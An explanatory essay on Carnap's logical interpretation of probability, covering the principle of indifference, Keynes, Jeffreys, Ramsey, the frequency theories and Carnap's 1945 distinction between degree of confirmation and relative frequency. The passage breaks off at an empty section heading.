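# Carnap's logical interpretation of probability, and whether objective and subjective probability can be combined in scientific inference

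## Logical, frequency and subjective theories of probability before 1945

Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) was a German-born philosopher and a leading member of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s and wanted to apply modern logic to philosophy. Probability was his main subject from the early 1940s until his death. Scientists use the word in more than one way. A doctor who states the probability that an inhabitant of the United States has blood group A is reporting a proportion, which a large enough survey could check. A physicist who calls a theory probable in the light of three experiments is instead judging how well the experiments support it. Carnap came to think that both uses were sound and that science needed an exact concept for each. Philosophers and statisticians still disagree about whether he was right and about how one kind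 of probability should influence the other.

Carnap joined the long-running debate about probability late. By 1940, the logical, frequency and subjective theories all had able defenders, several of whom believed that their own theory covered every legitimate use of the word "probability".

### The shared rules

The arithmetic was hardly in dispute. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov put it into its standard form in 1933. Philosophers mostly use a version in which statements have probabilities, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* lists its rules. Each statement gets a number from 0 to 1. A logical truth gets 1 and a contradiction gets 0. When two statements a and b cannot both be true, the probability of "a or b" is the sum p(a) + p(b), and it follows that p(not-a) = 1 − p(a). The conditional probability of a given b, written p(a|b), is the share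 of b's probability that falls on cases where a is true as well:

p(a|b) = p(a and b) / p(b), provided that p(b) is greater than 0.

Writing this formula once for p(h|e) and once for p(e|h), and eliminating the term that the two have in common, gives Bayes' theorem:

p(h|e) = p(e|h) × p(h) / p(e).

Here h is a hypothesis and e a piece of evidence. The prior, p(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone takes the evidence into account, and the posterior, p(h|e), is its probability afterwards. The other factor in the numerator, p(e|h), is the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true.

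Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and fills an urn with two blue balls and one red ball if it lands heads, or one blue and two red if it lands tails. Let h be the hypothesis that the urn has two blue balls. Its prior is 1/2. You draw a ball at random, and it is blue. A blue draw has likelihood 2/3 if h is true and 1/3 if it is false, so the overall probability of drawing blue is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior of (2/3 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 2/3. If you put the ball back and draw blue again, the same calculation with 2/3 as the prior gives 4/5. If the second ball is red instead, the probability returns to 1/2.

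Everything here depends on the initial probability of 1/2, which came from the coin. Without the coin, you would know only that the urn is one of the two sorts, and have no idea who filled it or how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that the rules of probability fix the extreme values 0 and 1 but don't otherwise determine initial probabilities, so a prior of 1/2 and a prior of 1/100 are both allowed. Much of the disagreement among the theories is about what, if anything, could determine the prior.

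### The principle of indifference

On the oldest view, possibilities are equally probable if the evidence gives no reason to prefer one to another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this the principle of indifference. A form of it had been central to the subject since the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose 1812 treatise completed what historians call the classical theory. Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided the cases are "equally possible".

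Possibility does not come in degrees, so critics asked what "equally possible" could mean in Laplace's definition of probability if not "equally probable", which would make the definition circular. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys accepted this criticism in a 1919 paper. They concluded that Laplace had not defined probability but had found a simple and important principle for reasoning with it.

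How much the principle can do is plain from Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that an urn contains a great many balls, some proportion r of them blue, and that every value of r from 0 to 1 is equally probable in advance. You draw s balls, putting each one back, and s1 of them are blue. Bayes' theorem now reweights each possible value of r by the probability that it would have produced those draws, r^s1 × (1 − r)^(s − s1). The probability that the next ball is blue is the average of r under the new weights, and the integral comes out very simply:

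(s1 + 1) / (s + 2).

Before any draw this is 1/2. After one blue ball it is 2/3, and after ten blue balls in ten draws it is 11/12. Laplace applied the formula to the sunrise, taking recorded history as five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days. He put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one, but said that someone who understood the cause of the regularity would put them far higher. The formula appears to turn ignorance and a count of past cases into a definite forecast, and many later writers doubted that it could. John Venn, the Victorian logician, did not take it seriously. Keynes thought it absurd to offer odds of two to one on the basis of a single instance.

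The principle itself had a worse problem, which Carnap (1955) illustrated briefly in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*. An urn contains balls that are each blue, red or yellow, and the person about to draw knows nothing about the numbers of each. She has no reason to favour either the hypothesis that the first ball will be blue or the hypothesis that it will not, so she gives each a probability of 1/2. "Not blue" means red or yellow, and since she has no reason to prefer one to the other, she gives each 1/4. But she could just as well have started with red and not-red, which would give 1/2 to red and 1/4 each to blue and yellow. The probability of blue is then both 1/2 and 1/4 on the same evidence. Laplace's rule also gives inconsistent probabilities if one applies it to each colour separately, because before the first draw it gives each colour 1/2, and the three add up to one and a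 half.

One could reply that she does have a reason to think "not blue" more probable than "blue", because she knows it covers two of the three colours, so each colour should get 1/3. That seems right for the urn, but it doesn't help in cases Keynes had already described. Someone who knows nothing of the areas or populations of countries has no reason to think that a certain man lives in France rather than Great Britain, France rather than Ireland, or France rather than the British Isles as a whole. The first two judgements together make the British Isles twice as probable as France, but the third makes them equally probable. Insisting that Great Britain and Ireland are two places and France only one would mean treating the number of names on a map as evidence about where people live.

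Quantities that vary continuously may have no natural list of cases. Keynes took an example from the German physiologist Johannes von Kries. If we know only that the specific volume of a substance (its volume per unit of mass) lies between 1 and 3, then by the principle it is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3. The substance's density is the reciprocal of its specific volume, so it must lie between 1/3 and 1, and by the principle it is as likely to lie above 2/3 as below. But a density above 2/3 means a specific volume below 1.5, so the specific volume is also as likely to fall below 1.5 as above it. The principle therefore gives conflicting answers depending on whether we describe the same physical fact by specific volume or by density.

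Keynes kept the principle of indifference but restricted it to a finite number of alternatives, none of which splits into further alternatives of the same kind. "Not blue" splits into red and yellow, so the principle does not give it the same probability as "blue". A range of volumes always contains smaller ranges, so the principle does not apply to it. Keynes tried to recover some of the geometrical cases by dividing a line into a finite number of small segments and treating those as the alternatives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his account gives no way to decide how many segments to use.

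### Keynes and Jeffreys: probability as a logical relation

Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), took probability to be part of logic. The premisses of a valid deductive argument guarantee its conclusion, but in most of the arguments that people rely on, in science and elsewhere, the premisses only give the conclusion some support. Keynes held that this support is a relation between propositions, just as deductive entailment is. On this view, when we say that Darwin gave good grounds for accepting natural selection, we mean that his evidence supports his conclusion to some degree, whether or not anybody sees it, and not merely that we feel inclined to agree with him.

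For Keynes, probability is a relation between a hypothesis and evidence, so calling a hypothesis probable without specifying the evidence is incomplete. He compared it with calling a place three miles distant without saying from where. The same hypothesis can have different probabilities on different evidence, and new evidence doesn't show that the old probability was mistaken, because it remains the probability on the old evidence. The evidence a person has depends on her circumstances, but what that evidence supports doesn't depend on her opinion. "A proposition is not probable because we think it so," Keynes wrote. He also thought that nobody could define this relation in simpler terms, and that one had to recognise it as one recognises that a conclusion follows from its premises.

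Keynes held that not all probabilities are numbers. He thought we could assign numbers only where we could divide a problem into equally probable alternatives, as with dice and cards. In other cases we can sometimes say that one conclusion is more probable than another, and sometimes not even that. He was prepared to argue that on some days when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely, and that we may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella. In Carnap's illustration of the view, the evidence may make it more probable that a couple's next child will be a boy than a girl, but the probability of a boy cannot be compared with the probability that shares in General Electric will go up tomorrow.

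Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value, and he did not think insurers refuted this by putting a figure on nearly anything. In August 1912 underwriters at Lloyd's of London were quoting 60 per cent to insure against the election of Woodrow Wilson as president of the United States, 30 per cent against William Howard Taft and 20 per cent against Theodore Roosevelt. These rates total 110 per cent, although the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot exceed 100. Keynes concluded that they were prices at which a broker could make money, not anybody's reasoned estimate of the three probabilities.

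The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys agreed that probability was a relation between a hypothesis and evidence, but he wanted every probability to have a numerical value because science is quantitative throughout. His *Theory of Probability* (1939) started from axioms for conditional probability and treated working scientists' estimation and testing problems as applications of Bayes' theorem. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Jeffreys, Harold* calls it the first modern book on Bayesian statistics and contrasts it with the work of R. A. Fisher, who was remaking statistics in the same years. Fisher used only the probability of the data given a hypothesis, whereas Jeffreys wanted the probability of the hypothesis given the data, for scientific laws as much as for the contents of urns. He described, in a passage reprinted in MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Probability*, how Newton's law of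 gravitation first became probable when it gave the right ratio between gravity at the earth's surface and the acceleration of the moon, and then became more probable as it fitted planets, satellites, comets and double stars. A single conflicting fact may be enough to reduce a law from practical certainty to impossibility.

Jeffreys needed prior probabilities for laws in order to calculate their posterior probabilities. He adopted the principle of indifference in nearly its old form, which says that hypotheses are equally probable when there is no reason to believe one rather than another. Carnap used the three-colour example against this wording and concluded that Jeffreys's system was inconsistent as it stood. Simply dropping the principle would not fix the system, because many of the book's main results depend on that principle.

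The verdict is correct about the wording but a little hard on the practice, because Jeffreys had an answer to the puzzle about volume and density. For a quantity v that can only be positive, he made the prior density proportional to 1/v rather than constant. If v is the specific volume, the physical density then has a prior of the same form, which removes the contradiction. The probability that the volume lies between 1 and 1.5 is about 0.37 whichever of the two quantities one starts from. By the second edition of *Theory of Probability*, in 1948, he had a general theory of such invariance. There is no similar method for deciding whether to divide an urn into two cases or three, and Jeffreys, like everybody else, relied on good sense for that.

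### Ramsey: probability as a person's degree of belief

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, was still an undergraduate when he attacked Keynes's theory in print. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, he knew Keynes well, had been discussing the *Treatise* with him, and published his criticism in a 1922 review. He developed it in "Truth and Probability", a 1926 paper published after his death. Keynes says that we can perceive probability relations between propositions, at least in some cases, and Ramsey's main objection was that he did "not perceive them".

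Ramsey's first argument, that he could not perceive the probability relations Keynes described, is a psychological one, as Patrick Suppes observes in *Ramsey's psychological theory of belief*. As it stands, it is not a strong argument. Failing to see that a proof is valid does not show that it is invalid, and Keynes had allowed that some people might have more logical insight than others. Ramsey's second point is harder to answer. He suspected that other people did not perceive the relations either, because they agreed so little about which relation connects any two propositions. If probability is a branch of logic, the simplest pairs of propositions, such as "this is red" and "that is red", ought to be its easiest cases, as "p and q, therefore p" is an easy case of deduction. Yet nobody claims to know what degree of support one gives to the other.

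Ramsey proposed starting from the beliefs people actually have. He thought a belief is above all a basis for action, so we can measure its strength by what a person will risk on it. Suppose a traveller at a crossroads takes the right-hand road, thinking it is probably the correct one, and then sees a man half a mile away across the fields. Whether he goes over to ask depends on how tiresome the detour is, how bad it would be to arrive at the wrong place, and how sure he is of his road. If the first two are fixed, the distance he is prepared to walk measures his confidence. In the simpler case of a bet, someone who regards 3 to 2 as fair odds on an event believes in it to degree 3/5, which is the same as thinking £3 a fair price for a ticket that pays £5 if the event happens. Ramsey knew that a pound matters more to a poor man than to a rich one and that some people enjoy gambling, so in the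 full theory he replaced money with a person's preferences among outcomes. A particular person's degree of belief is called subjective probability, or credence, and the theory requires it to obey the rules of probability.

Lloyd's quotations of 1912 illustrate why degrees of belief should obey rules. Suppose a man believes to degree 0.6 that Wilson will win, 0.3 that Taft will and 0.2 that Roosevelt will. He is offered three tickets, each of which pays £100 if its candidate wins. Given his beliefs, £60, £30 and £20 are fair prices, so he buys all three for £110. At most one candidate can win, so he gets back £100 if it is one of the three and nothing if it is somebody else. He therefore loses at least £10 whoever wins. If his numbers had added up to less than 1, and one of the three was sure to win, he would have lost by selling the tickets instead. Ramsey called such beliefs inconsistent,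 and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently reached a similar result. On their view, the rules of probability are the conditions a set of beliefs must satisfy so that an opponent cannot devise bets that guarantee a loss.

That explains the rules without appealing to logical perception, but it leaves a great deal open. Somebody who believes to degree 0.98 that the first ball will be blue, and to degree 0.01 each that it will be red or yellow, is consistent even if nothing has led her to expect blue. Keynes reviewed Ramsey's papers in 1931 and conceded the main point, that the calculus of probabilities is a matter of consistency among beliefs. He still did not think that Ramsey had explained what makes some degrees of belief rational and others not. The subjective theory had little influence among Carnap's philosophical allies for a long time. Sznajder (2021), in *Probability and confirmation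 in logical empiricism*, dates its real entry into their discussions to the 1950s, when the American statistician Leonard Savage made it popular.

### Frequency theories and the single event

Most scientists of the period would have found all this irrelevant. They dealt with probabilities in mortality tables, measurements of inherited traits and the physics of gases, where a probability looked like a proportion. Venn and the English mathematician Robert Leslie Ellis had proposed defining probability as a proportion in the nineteenth century. Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician who taught in Berlin, developed the proposal into a full theory in 1928.

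Von Mises's basic notion is the collective, a long sequence of similar events, such as the throws of one die or the deaths of insured men of forty, which he idealised as infinite. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a collective must meet two conditions. First, the relative frequency of each result must approach a fixed limit as the sequence grows. Second, the results must be irregular, meaning that no rule for selecting members in advance, by their position or by earlier results, changes the limit. Tosses that alternate strictly between heads and tails meet the first condition, with a limit of 1/2, but fail the second, since someone who bets only on every other toss can win each time. Von Mises called the second condition the impossibility of a gambling system and compared it to the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. He thought that we believe in both impossibilities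 because of long experience of failed attempts. The probability of a result is the limit of its relative frequency in the collective.

The principle of indifference fails if probability is defined as frequency. Carnap imagines an observer who knows that a die is heavily loaded towards one face but not which face. The principle gives each face a probability of 1/6 for him. This contradicts what he already knows if it is a forecast of frequencies, but it is sensible as advice about betting, because he has no reason to prefer any one face to the others. Carnap thought Laplace had surely meant the principle as advice of this kind. The frequency theorists supposed that they were making Laplace's concept more exact, but they had replaced it with a different one.

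The frequency theorists gained exactness but could no longer assign probabilities to single events. Von Mises held that there is no probability of Germany's being at war with Liberia at some future time, because the question belongs to no long sequence of similar events. He also denied that his theory could attach any number to the plausibility of general relativity, since a scientific theory is either true or false once and for all. Jeffreys, meanwhile, was attaching such numbers to Newton's law. A word can be reserved for technical use, as physicists have done with "work", but reserving "probability" in this way does not answer a patient who asks about her chances in an operation, because she is not asking about an infinite sequence.

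Hans Reichenbach, who led the Berlin group allied to the Vienna Circle, was less willing to abandon such questions. In a book of 1935 he too defined probability as the limit of a relative frequency, with a weaker condition on irregularity, and he insisted that the definition could cover every use of probability, including for theories and single events. On his view, a single event has a probability only in a derived sense. To find it, one looks for the narrowest class of similar events for which stable statistics exist, and adopts the frequency in that class as what he called a posit, a kind of provisional wager. If 12 per cent of patients of a certain age with a certain disease die within a year, one posits 0.12 for this patient. Sznajder notes that this advice is circular, because knowing that the statistics are stable already requires an inference from past cases to future ones. Which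 class to choose is a further problem, and it was still open after Reichenbach's death.

Defining probability as the limit of a frequency in an infinite sequence also raised a problem, because we observe only finite runs, and any finite run is compatible with any limit. Reichenbach recommended using the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the limit, a policy philosophers call the straight rule. He defended it on the pragmatic ground that, if a limit exists, the rule's estimates will eventually come as close to it as anyone could wish. Nobody can say in advance how many draws that will take. Countless other rules, including Laplace's, also converge on the limit, and their early estimates can differ widely. After one blue ball, for example, the straight rule gives a probability of 1 for blue on the next draw, while Laplace's rule gives 2/3.

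### Carnap's nearest predecessors

The logical conception reached the Vienna Circle separately, through a few remarks in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* of 1921. Wittgenstein treated the probability that one proposition gives to another as a ratio of possible cases. Take the evidence "it is raining or it is windy". Of the four combinations of rain or no rain with wind or no wind, three make the evidence true, and in two of those three it is raining. So the evidence gives "it is raining" a probability of 2/3. This probability comes from counting combinations, without reference to frequencies, anyone's confidence or Keynes's special power of perception. But the count gives each combination the same weight, so it still uses the principle of indifference, now applied to complete descriptions of a very small world.

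Friedrich Waismann, another member of the Circle, gave talks on the idea in 1929 and developed it in print the next year. Sznajder reports that he called for an account of logical probability that would also explain how it relates to frequencies. Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum, a logician from Warsaw, criticised Reichenbach's attempt to base a logic on frequencies, and in 1940 she published axioms for confirmation as a function of the hypothesis and the evidence.

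On a visit to Vienna in 1929, the Finnish philosopher Eino Kaila complained to Carnap that his first major book did not discuss probability. In "Testability and Meaning" (1936–37), Carnap wrote about confirmation but doubted that the degree of confirmation could be a probability in the sense of a limiting frequency. Early in 1941 he went back to Keynes and Jeffreys, and from then on he worked on the logical concept of probability.

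### Two senses of "objective"

Keynes and von Mises both called probability objective, but they meant different things by it. An example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, borrowed by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the difference. Suppose you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, but you have no information about which. You could reasonably say that the probability of heads is 1/2, since your evidence favours neither possibility. You could also reasonably say that it is either 0 or 1 and you do not know which. The second answer is about the coin, and its truth does not depend on anyone having thought about the matter. Looking at the coin would reveal this probability without changing it. But if you saw a head on one side, the probability in the first sense would rise from 1/2 to 1, even though the coin had not changed.

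A frequency is objective because it is a fact about the world, which people can discover or get wrong when they investigate. Keynes claimed a different kind of objectivity for logical probability. It varies with the evidence, and people have different evidence, but once the evidence is fixed, so is the probability, whatever anyone wishes and however confident they feel. Ramsey's credences are objective in neither sense, although the rules of probability limit how they may fit together. Suppose that two people both know only that the coin has two heads or two tails, and that one believes in heads to degree 1/2 and the other to degree 9/10. Either of them can pass Ramsey's test, but on Keynes's view the second has made a mistake, even if the coin lands heads.

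## 1945: Carnap's case for two concepts of probability

Carnap thought that Keynes and von Mises had each described something objective, and that both accounts could be accepted. He argued this in "The Two Concepts of Probability", a paper for a symposium in the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. According to his diary, he finished the manuscript on 28 December 1944 and had it ready for Marvin Farber, the journal's editor, by 3 February 1945. In the paper he examined what the proponents of existing definitions of probability had been trying to define, and offered no new definition of his own.

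### Explication

A theory of probability starts from a word that people already use vaguely. Carnap described the theorist's job as replacing this vague concept, the explicandum, with an exact one that can be used in its place, the explicatum. He called such a replacement an explication, and gave the number three as an example. People could count to three before Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell defined the number as the class of all triples, but their definition gave logicians an exact concept to use in proofs.

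In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap said that in a good explication, the new concept (the explicatum) should be close enough to the old one (the explicandum) to replace it in most uses. It should also have exact rules, help scientists state general laws, and be as simple as those demands allow. Sometimes a less close match is more useful, as when zoologists excluded whales from their concept of fish. Because the explicandum is vague, nobody can prove that an explicatum is correct. One can ask how well it works, but only after identifying the explicandum it is supposed to replace, and Carnap thought that writers on probability had mostly skipped this step.

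Carnap therefore collected the phrases that writers on probability used to introduce their subject, such as degree of belief, degree of reasonable expectation, degree of possibility, nearness to certainty, partial truth and relative frequency. He found chiefly two concepts behind them, which he marked with subscripts. Probability1 is degree of confirmation, or how strongly evidence e supports hypothesis h. Probability2 is the long-run relative frequency of one property among things that have another. Ramsey had similarly allowed in 1926 that statisticians and logicians were probably discussing different things.

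If Carnap was right, most of the quarrel rested on a misunderstanding. Von Mises's definition fails as an account of how well three experiments support a theory, and Keynes's fails as an account of a mortality table, but neither man was trying to explicate the other's concept. Carnap later argued that the word "probability" had changed its meaning without anyone noticing. Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (*The Art of Conjecture*, 1713) dealt with judging hypotheses on evidence. As statistical methods spread through the sciences in the nineteenth century, scientists turned their attention to frequencies and began using the word for those instead.

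### Three forms of confirmation

Carnap distinguished a positive, a comparative and a metrical concept of confirmation, which differ in precision. We can describe heat in much the same three ways, by calling a room warm, calling it warmer than the next room, or giving its temperature. A doctor who reports that a test result supports a diagnosis uses the positive concept. A juror who thinks it more probable that witness A lied than that witness B did uses the comparative one. The metrical concept assigns a number, as in c(h, e) = 3/5.

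If c(h, e) = 3/5, then anyone who has evidence e and no other relevant knowledge would be unreasonable to bet on h at odds higher than 3 to 2. This is close to Ramsey's measure of belief, except that it concerns the odds a person with this evidence ought to accept rather than the odds she would in fact accept. Carnap knew that in ordinary speech even scientists seldom say more than "probable" or "more probable", and that Keynes doubted whether they usually could. Carnap believed that a metrical concept could be constructed, but the distinction between probability1 and probability2 does not depend on constructing one, because each has a classificatory, a comparative and a metrical form.

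### The two concepts compared

| | Probability1 | Probability2 |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | A hypothesis and a body of evidence, both of them statements | Two properties, or two kinds of event |
| Example | "On the evidence at the trial, the defendant is very probably innocent" | "3 per cent of the molecules in this hydrogen have a kinetic energy in this interval" |
| Kind of statement | Logical: its truth depends only on the content of h and e and on the definition of c | Factual: its truth depends on how the molecules are moving |
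| How to find the value | Analyse h and e, and calculate | Observe a sample, and infer the frequency in the rest |
| What new observations do | They provide new evidence, on which h may have a different value; the value on the old evidence stands | They may give reason to think that an earlier statement of the frequency was false |

Carnap held that degree of confirmation is probability1 alone, not a mixture of a logical part and an empirical part. Scientists need both concepts, often together, because they collect evidence and form hypotheses about frequencies. Suppose a drug cured 20 of 30 patients in a trial, and someone proposes that the long-run cure rate lies between 60 and 70 per cent. This hypothesis is about a probability2, and the degree to which the trial supports it is a probability1.

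A statement about a frequency can therefore have a probability1. The drug's cure rate is a matter of fact that the trial leaves uncertain, so a hypothesis about it can have a probability1 of, say, 0.5. A statement of probability1, however, cannot have an intermediate probability1. If c(h, e) = 2/3 is correct, it follows from the definition of c and the content of h and e. It is then a logical truth and gets the value 1 on any evidence, while the claim that c(h, e) = 1/2 is a contradiction and gets 0. Somebody may not know which is right, just as most people do not know the fiftieth digit of π, but she would need to do a calculation to find out, and data from more patients would not help.

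Hans Reichenbach, by contrast, held that every probability is a frequency. We never observe a long-run frequency in full, so a statement about one is itself only probable. For Reichenbach, that probability had to be another frequency, about which we are again uncertain. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938) he accepted this consequence and introduced an infinite scale of probabilities at different logical levels. With Carnap's two concepts, the series ends after one step. This requires an idealisation, since real people can reasonably be unsure of an unproved theorem and Carnap's probability1 cannot represent their uncertainty.

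### Does logical probability violate empiricism?

Carnap was a leading empiricist, and empiricists had a standing objection to logical probability. They held that claims about the world must be testable by observation, and Reichenbach argued that a claim about the probability of a single event is not. For example, someone might say that the next throw of a die has a 5/6 probability of showing something other than a one. A one would not refute this statement, which allows for that result. Any other face would not prove it, because that face could also have come up if the probability were 1/6. One throw is even less able to distinguish 5/6 from 3/4. Keynes's fallback of only comparing probabilities does not help, because if two incompatible events have probabilities of 1/6 and 1/4, either may happen, and neither outcome shows which was more probable.

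Reichenbach also objected to how defenders of logical probability obtain their numbers. A defender has to start from equally possible cases and know that they are equal without having observed any frequencies. If he then expects the six faces of a die to turn up equally often, he is assuming that the world conforms to his reason. Reichenbach compared this with Kant's doctrine that we can know some facts about the world independently of experience, a doctrine that the Vienna and Berlin groups had both rejected.

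Carnap answered with an example. Suppose that the probability1 of rain tomorrow, given a set of meteorological observations, is 1/5. This statement describes how the prediction is related to the report of those observations, not a physical property of tomorrow's rain, so tomorrow's weather can neither verify nor refute it. Carnap compared this with a logician's assertion that "it will rain tomorrow" follows from "it will rain and be windy tomorrow". The logician doesn't have to wait for tomorrow to assert this, and nobody would call it a claim to unearned knowledge. Carnap regarded probability1 as a partial version of the same relation. He argued that only a factual claim made without sufficient evidence can violate empiricism.

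This answers the demand for verification, because Reichenbach made that demand of forecasts, and a statement of probability1 is not a forecast. It also answers part of the second complaint, since assigning a probability1 of 1/6 to each face of a die does not predict that the faces will come up equally often. But by removing factual content from these statements, Carnap made it more pressing to explain why anyone should act on them.

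### The dispute with Reichenbach

In 1938 Reichenbach had given the name "disparity conception" to the view that the word "probability" has two meanings, and he defended the identity conception against it. He granted that the probability of an event can be distinguished from the probability of a proposition about the event, but he held that the difference is only formal, because the probability of a proposition is also a frequency, counted among propositions.

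Reichenbach deliberately chose examples that seem hard to explain as frequencies. Historians think it very probable that Napoleon was ill during the battle of Leipzig, and less probable that Caspar Hauser, a foundling who turned up in Nuremberg in 1828, was the son of a prince. Each claim is about a single case, but the first comes from a type of chronicle that has usually proved right when historians could check it, and the second from a type that has often proved wrong. According to Reichenbach, the probabilities are these rates of success. On his view, a doctor who says that a patient will probably die is likewise referring to how often such patients die, even if his listener wants to know only about her friend.

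Carnap's reply turns on a case with simple numbers. An observer has examined 30 things that have a property M1, and found that 20 of them also have M2. He knows that another thing, b, has M1, and wants to know whether it has M2. On any sensible definition of c, the degree of confirmation of "b has M2" will be 2/3 or close to it. Carnap took it to be exactly 2/3 for simplicity, and argued that even then the identity conception has run together three different things:

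- the observed frequency, 20 out of 30, which is a fact about the sample and part of the evidence;
- the long-run frequency of M2 among all things with M1, which is a probability2 and which the observer does not know;
- the degree to which the evidence confirms that b has M2, which is a probability1.

Further observations show the difference between the observed frequency, the long-run frequency and the degree of confirmation. If the observer examines another 30 things with M1 and finds M2 in only 10, the observed frequency becomes 30 out of 60, or 1/2, but the long-run frequency does not change. The degree of confirmation is about 1/2 on the enlarged evidence and still 2/3 on the original evidence. Carnap compared the match between observed frequency and degree of confirmation to the way a column of mercury gives the temperature. The volume of the mercury and the temperature may be the same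 number on suitable scales, but this does not mean that temperature is a volume.

Reichenbach's own treatment of single cases supports Carnap. His rule of the narrowest class assigns a man of forty with tuberculosis the death rate of tubercular men of forty, until an X-ray lets the doctor place him in a narrower class. Reichenbach called a frequency applied to a single case in this way a weight, and he himself concluded that the weight depends on the state of our knowledge as well as on the event. When the X-ray arrives, the weight assigned to the man's death changes, although no frequency in any class of patients has changed. A number that changes with the evidence in this way functions as probability1, even if it comes from a mortality table.

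Reichenbach could, however, explain why the number is useful. Suppose an event happens in half the cases of some class. Someone who always bets on it will be right half the time. Now suppose the class divides into two equal parts, and the event happens in 1/4 of cases in one part and 3/4 in the other. If he bets against it in the first part and for it in the second, he will be right 75 per cent of the time. Reichenbach applied the same reasoning to events that never recur. In his view, every decision belongs to the long series a person makes over a lifetime, and someone who always goes by the best available frequencies will do best over that series.

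The argument assumes that every decision has its own frequency, which Carnap doubted. The evidence against a defendant may be so particular that it could fit no one else. If it does fit several people, the juror does not know how many of them are innocent, but can still reasonably judge that the defendant is probably innocent. Reichenbach would reply that the juror is relying on past cases with similar evidence. But picking out those cases requires knowing which similarities matter, and a juror who knows that already has views about what the evidence supports.

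### Probability1 as an estimate of probability2

In *Probability as a Guide in Life* (1947), a talk given in Chicago in May 1945, Carnap asked why a purely logical statement should guide anyone's actions. He began with an observer who measures a rod three times and gets 80.0, 80.1 and 80.5. If no measurement is more reliable than the others, the best estimate of the rod's length is their mean, 80.2. The statement that the rod is 80.2 long is factual, and the observer does not know it to be true. The probability that the length is exactly 80.2 is zero, and Carnap put the probability that it lies between 80.15 and 80.25 at well under a half. But the observer does know that 80.2 is the best estimate on these three readings. This follows from the definition of "best estimate" and will remain correct even if later measurements all come out near 81. The observer acts on this estimate when he cuts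 a shelf to fit the rod.

Now suppose that a random sample of eighty people in Chicago includes sixty who have some property M, and that c gives a probability of 0.73 to the hypothesis that a further person, chosen at random, has M. Carnap chose 0.73 so that readers would not confuse it with the sample's 0.75. He defined the estimate of an unknown quantity as the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its degree of confirmation on the evidence. If the possible values are r1, r2, …, rn, and hi is the hypothesis that the true value is ri, then the estimate is

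r1 × c(h1, e) + r2 × c(h2, e) + … + rn × c(hn, e).

It follows that the estimated frequency of M is also 0.73. Each person outside the sample counts as 1 if he or she has M and as 0 otherwise, so the estimate for one person is 1 × 0.73 + 0 × 0.27 = 0.73. The estimate is the same for every other person outside the sample, provided that c treats individuals alike, a condition Carnap called symmetry. These estimates can be added, so among m such people the estimated number with M is 0.73 × m, and the estimated proportion is 0.73. Carnap stated this result for the whole city. It is exact only for the people outside the sample, but the eighty people in the sample make no noticeable difference in a population of over three million.

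Carnap uses this result to connect the two concepts. In cases like this one, a probability1 equals the best estimate, on the available evidence, of a probability2. The observer can bet on the next person at odds of up to 73 to 27, or plan for a city in which 73 per cent of people have M, for the same reason. If a full census showed the true proportion to be 0.6, that would not make 0.73 the wrong estimate on the evidence of the eighty. Carnap answered the charge that he was drawing practical advice from pure logic by saying that the logical statement guides people only in combination with the observations.

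The theorem links the two concepts more weakly than one might hope. Carnap proved it for every symmetrical function c, and such functions can differ widely. Laplace's rule gives the next person a probability of 61/82, or about 0.744, which makes 0.744 the best estimate of the frequency. A function that ignored the sample and gave everyone a probability of 1/2 would also satisfy the theorem, and would make 1/2 the best estimate. Because "best" here means best according to c, the theorem cannot show which c to use. Moreover, probability1 can be read as an estimate of frequency only where the hypothesis concerns a member of some population. Carnap wanted a probability1 for scientific theories too, but there is no population of universes in which general relativity's degree of confirmation could estimate how often it is true.

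Carnap did not claim to have justified induction. Gustav Bergmann, another philosopher from the Vienna Circle, had objected that the new calculus reconstructed nothing, because people have no beliefs about induction for it to make exact. Carnap replied that scientists largely agree in how they reason from evidence, without stating rules, and that making the rules explicit was worthwhile whether or not anyone could show that they must work. He kept the estimate reading in *Logical Foundations of Probability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* compares this reading with the later work of David Lewis, who also wanted a principle connecting two kinds of probability but replaced Carnap's pair with credence and chance.

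### One die and three observers

In his 1955 lecture, Carnap illustrated the distinction with three observers of the same die. The first knows only that the die is a regular cube, and for him each face has a probability1 of 1/6. The second, who appears in Carnap's defence of the principle of indifference, also knows that the die is loaded but not towards which face, and for him the values are the same. The third knows that the load favours the ace, and for her the ace has a probability1 above 1/6. The die cannot have different properties for different people, so probability1 cannot be a property of the die.

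The die has a probability2 for the ace, which all three observers would have to discover by throwing or examining it. Carnap's account of probability2 had shifted a little since 1945. He now said that a physicist who finds a new die to be perfectly regular may state that the probability of an ace is 1/6, meaning that a long series of throws would show that frequency. The statement would hold even if someone destroyed the die before anybody threw it. Strictly, it describes the die's physical state by its effects, as a statement about elasticity describes a material by how it behaves under strain.

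Carnap then argued that probability2 appears in the statements of science, such as a report on a population or a law of radioactive decay, while probability1 appears only in judgements about those statements, such as the judgement that certain measurements strongly support the law. He concluded that probability1 belongs, strictly speaking, to the methodology of science. A physics textbook could state every law without it, but physicists would need some such concept to decide which laws to include.

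### The symposium and the terms of peace

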